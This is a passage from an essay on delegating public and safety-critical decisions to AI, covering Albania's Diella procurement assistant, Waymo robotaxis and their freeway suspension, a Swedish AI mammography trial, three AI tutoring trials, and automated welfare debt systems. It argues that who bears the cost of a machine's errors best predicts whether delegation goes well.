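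Rama did little to separate the project from the agency's old leadership. When he introduced AKSHI's new director, he thanked the previous one at length and named her among Diella's creators, according to the Albanian Council of Ministers. He left the question of guilt to the courts. He also told the staff that if they switched off the lights in their building, Albania would "return to the stone age in terms of public services". He meant this as praise, but it also fairly describes how hard it would be to take the work away from them.

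But AKSHI's staff have put more than 1,000 public services online, and Jakes reports that Diella's help with applications replaced a system in which people paid bribes for documents and appointments. Even if AKSHI's managers rigged contracts, the agency could still build good software. The Albanian state also produced the special prosecutors who brought the case, and a legal scholar whom Jakes interviewed pointed out that the government had not interfered with their investigation. A state can fail badly in one office and work well in another, so reformers do not have to choose the failing office to build the system.

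The claim that a failing system will also run its replacement badly remains untested in Albania, because Diella has not yet replaced anyone in procurement. Auditors could test Diella before it does by giving it the files of 200 old tenders, including some that courts have since found to be corrupt, and comparing its warnings with those of experienced investigators who have not seen the verdicts. AKSHI should not choose the files or know which ones were corrupt. If Diella missed most of the rigged tenders, the public would find out without losing any money.

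### Cars without drivers

Waymo's taxis have no one at the wheel, so the software has complete control over steering and braking. Remote staff can provide guidance when the software can't resolve a situation, but they do not drive the car. Human drivers are a fairly good baseline, since most trips end safely, but they kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. This is excellent evidence that a machine can be much safer than people at a difficult task, even when people are not especially bad at it. It is weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect them to have only about three over that distance,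 and a difference of a few deaths could be luck.

An average over 270 million miles also includes very few unusual situations, and cars that share software can easily all make the same strange mistake. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch that was closed for construction. One of them tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and paused its driverless freeway trips across the country, for the second time that year. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

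California's regulators withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways while its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. They could withdraw only that permission because Waymo's authority was already divided by type of road. The withdrawal also caused passengers little disruption, because they could take a taxi or drive themselves. The regulators took every car off the freeways at once, without waiting for a passenger to complain, whereas Australia's welfare tribunal could only cancel one debt at a time.

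### Breast cancer screening

Swedish researchers tested AI in breast cancer screening, where the human baseline was already high. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or a reading in which radiologists used AI. The AI gave each image a risk score. One radiologist read most images, and two read those with the highest scores, with suspicious areas marked on the screen. Radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for further tests.

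Gommers and colleagues published the trial's full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results had shown that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI.

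A screening programme could find more cancers by finding tumours that would never have become dangerous, so the researchers also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. These cancers, which tend to be aggressive, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that AI did not make screening worse, which was the main worry, and promising evidence that AI improved it.

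Radiologists could still overrule the AI on every image they read, but its score determined whether a second person would look. If it gave a low score to an image with a tumour, one radiologist had to catch the mistake alone. The trial delegated a real decision to the AI, but only about how to allocate experts' time. Half of the women received the old service, so the researchers could measure the effects of delegating. Trials like this are also the best way to find out whether radiologists lose skill as they come to rely on AI.

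### Three trials of AI tutors

If bad human services leave more room for improvement, AI should help most where people currently get the least support. Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 seem at first to fit this idea.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and is more than a typical year's progress there. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, much like those from the exercises alone. Students seldom used the tutor, though it was only a click away. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared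 sections of the same course at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

The largest gain was in Sierra Leone, a poor country with overstretched schools, and the loss was at a university in Tennessee, where teaching is presumably better. But the trials differed in almost everything else. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while the Tennessee students could ignore the tutor. The students also differed in age and used different software, and a maths test does not measure the same thing as a final grade. The university students may have done worse because they let the tutor think for them, and the students in Sierra Leone might have let it do so too if their teachers had not been in the room.

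A finding from Sierra Leone counts against the idea more directly, because stronger students gained the most even though weaker students had more to gain. People often need some knowledge to ask a tutor a useful question or notice a poor answer. A low baseline may therefore increase the possible benefit while making it harder to obtain. A fairer test would give the same tutor, with the same kind of teacher-led lessons, to randomly chosen classes in both good and bad schools and compare their gains on one exam.

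None of the tutors had authority over anyone, and the worst result was a lower grade. The trial was worth running despite such a bad result, mainly because the university could discover the harm after one course and stop.

### Who loses when the machine is wrong

How well people did the job before does not distinguish the cases that went well from those that went badly. Swedish radiologists were among the best human performers in any of these cases, and AI still improved on their results. Michigan's agency replaced an obsolete computer system with a much worse one. The amount of authority given to the machines does not distinguish the cases either, since Waymo's machines have full control of a car at speed.

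A better guide is who loses money or reputation when the machine makes a mistake. Waymo pays for crashes and can lose its permits. A hospital that misses a tumour has to treat a sicker patient later. But every false debt looked like a saving in Australia's budget, and Michigan collected a fourfold penalty whenever MiDAS wrongly accused someone who did not fight back. The officials in charge had little reason to look for errors that brought in money, and the people harmed by them were poor, often did not know how the calculation worked, and had to prove their innocence one at a time.

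It also matters when people measure a system's errors. The Swedish researchers compared AI with radiologists before recommending wider use, and Waymo spent years driving with a person at the wheel. Australia and Michigan worked out how often their systems were wrong only after courts had become involved. Some errors are also harder to see than others. A crash is obvious, but an unjustified debt looks like a justified one until somebody finds the payslips. Judges' bail decisions are hard to check for a similar reason.

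These few cases are not a random sample. A program that wrongly accuses hundreds of thousands of people becomes better known than one that does a mediocre job. The failures also came from older and cruder software than the successes, so some of the difference may be technical. But the software can't fully explain the failures, because both governments could have found the averaging error by checking a few payslips with a calculator.

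Albania's plans for procurement look more like the failures in this respect. A company that wins a rigged tender and an official who takes a share of the money both profit from a wrong evaluation, and the taxpayers who lose will rarely hear of it. The losing bidders have the best reason to check Diella's work. They will need to see how it scored every bid and be able to appeal without fear.
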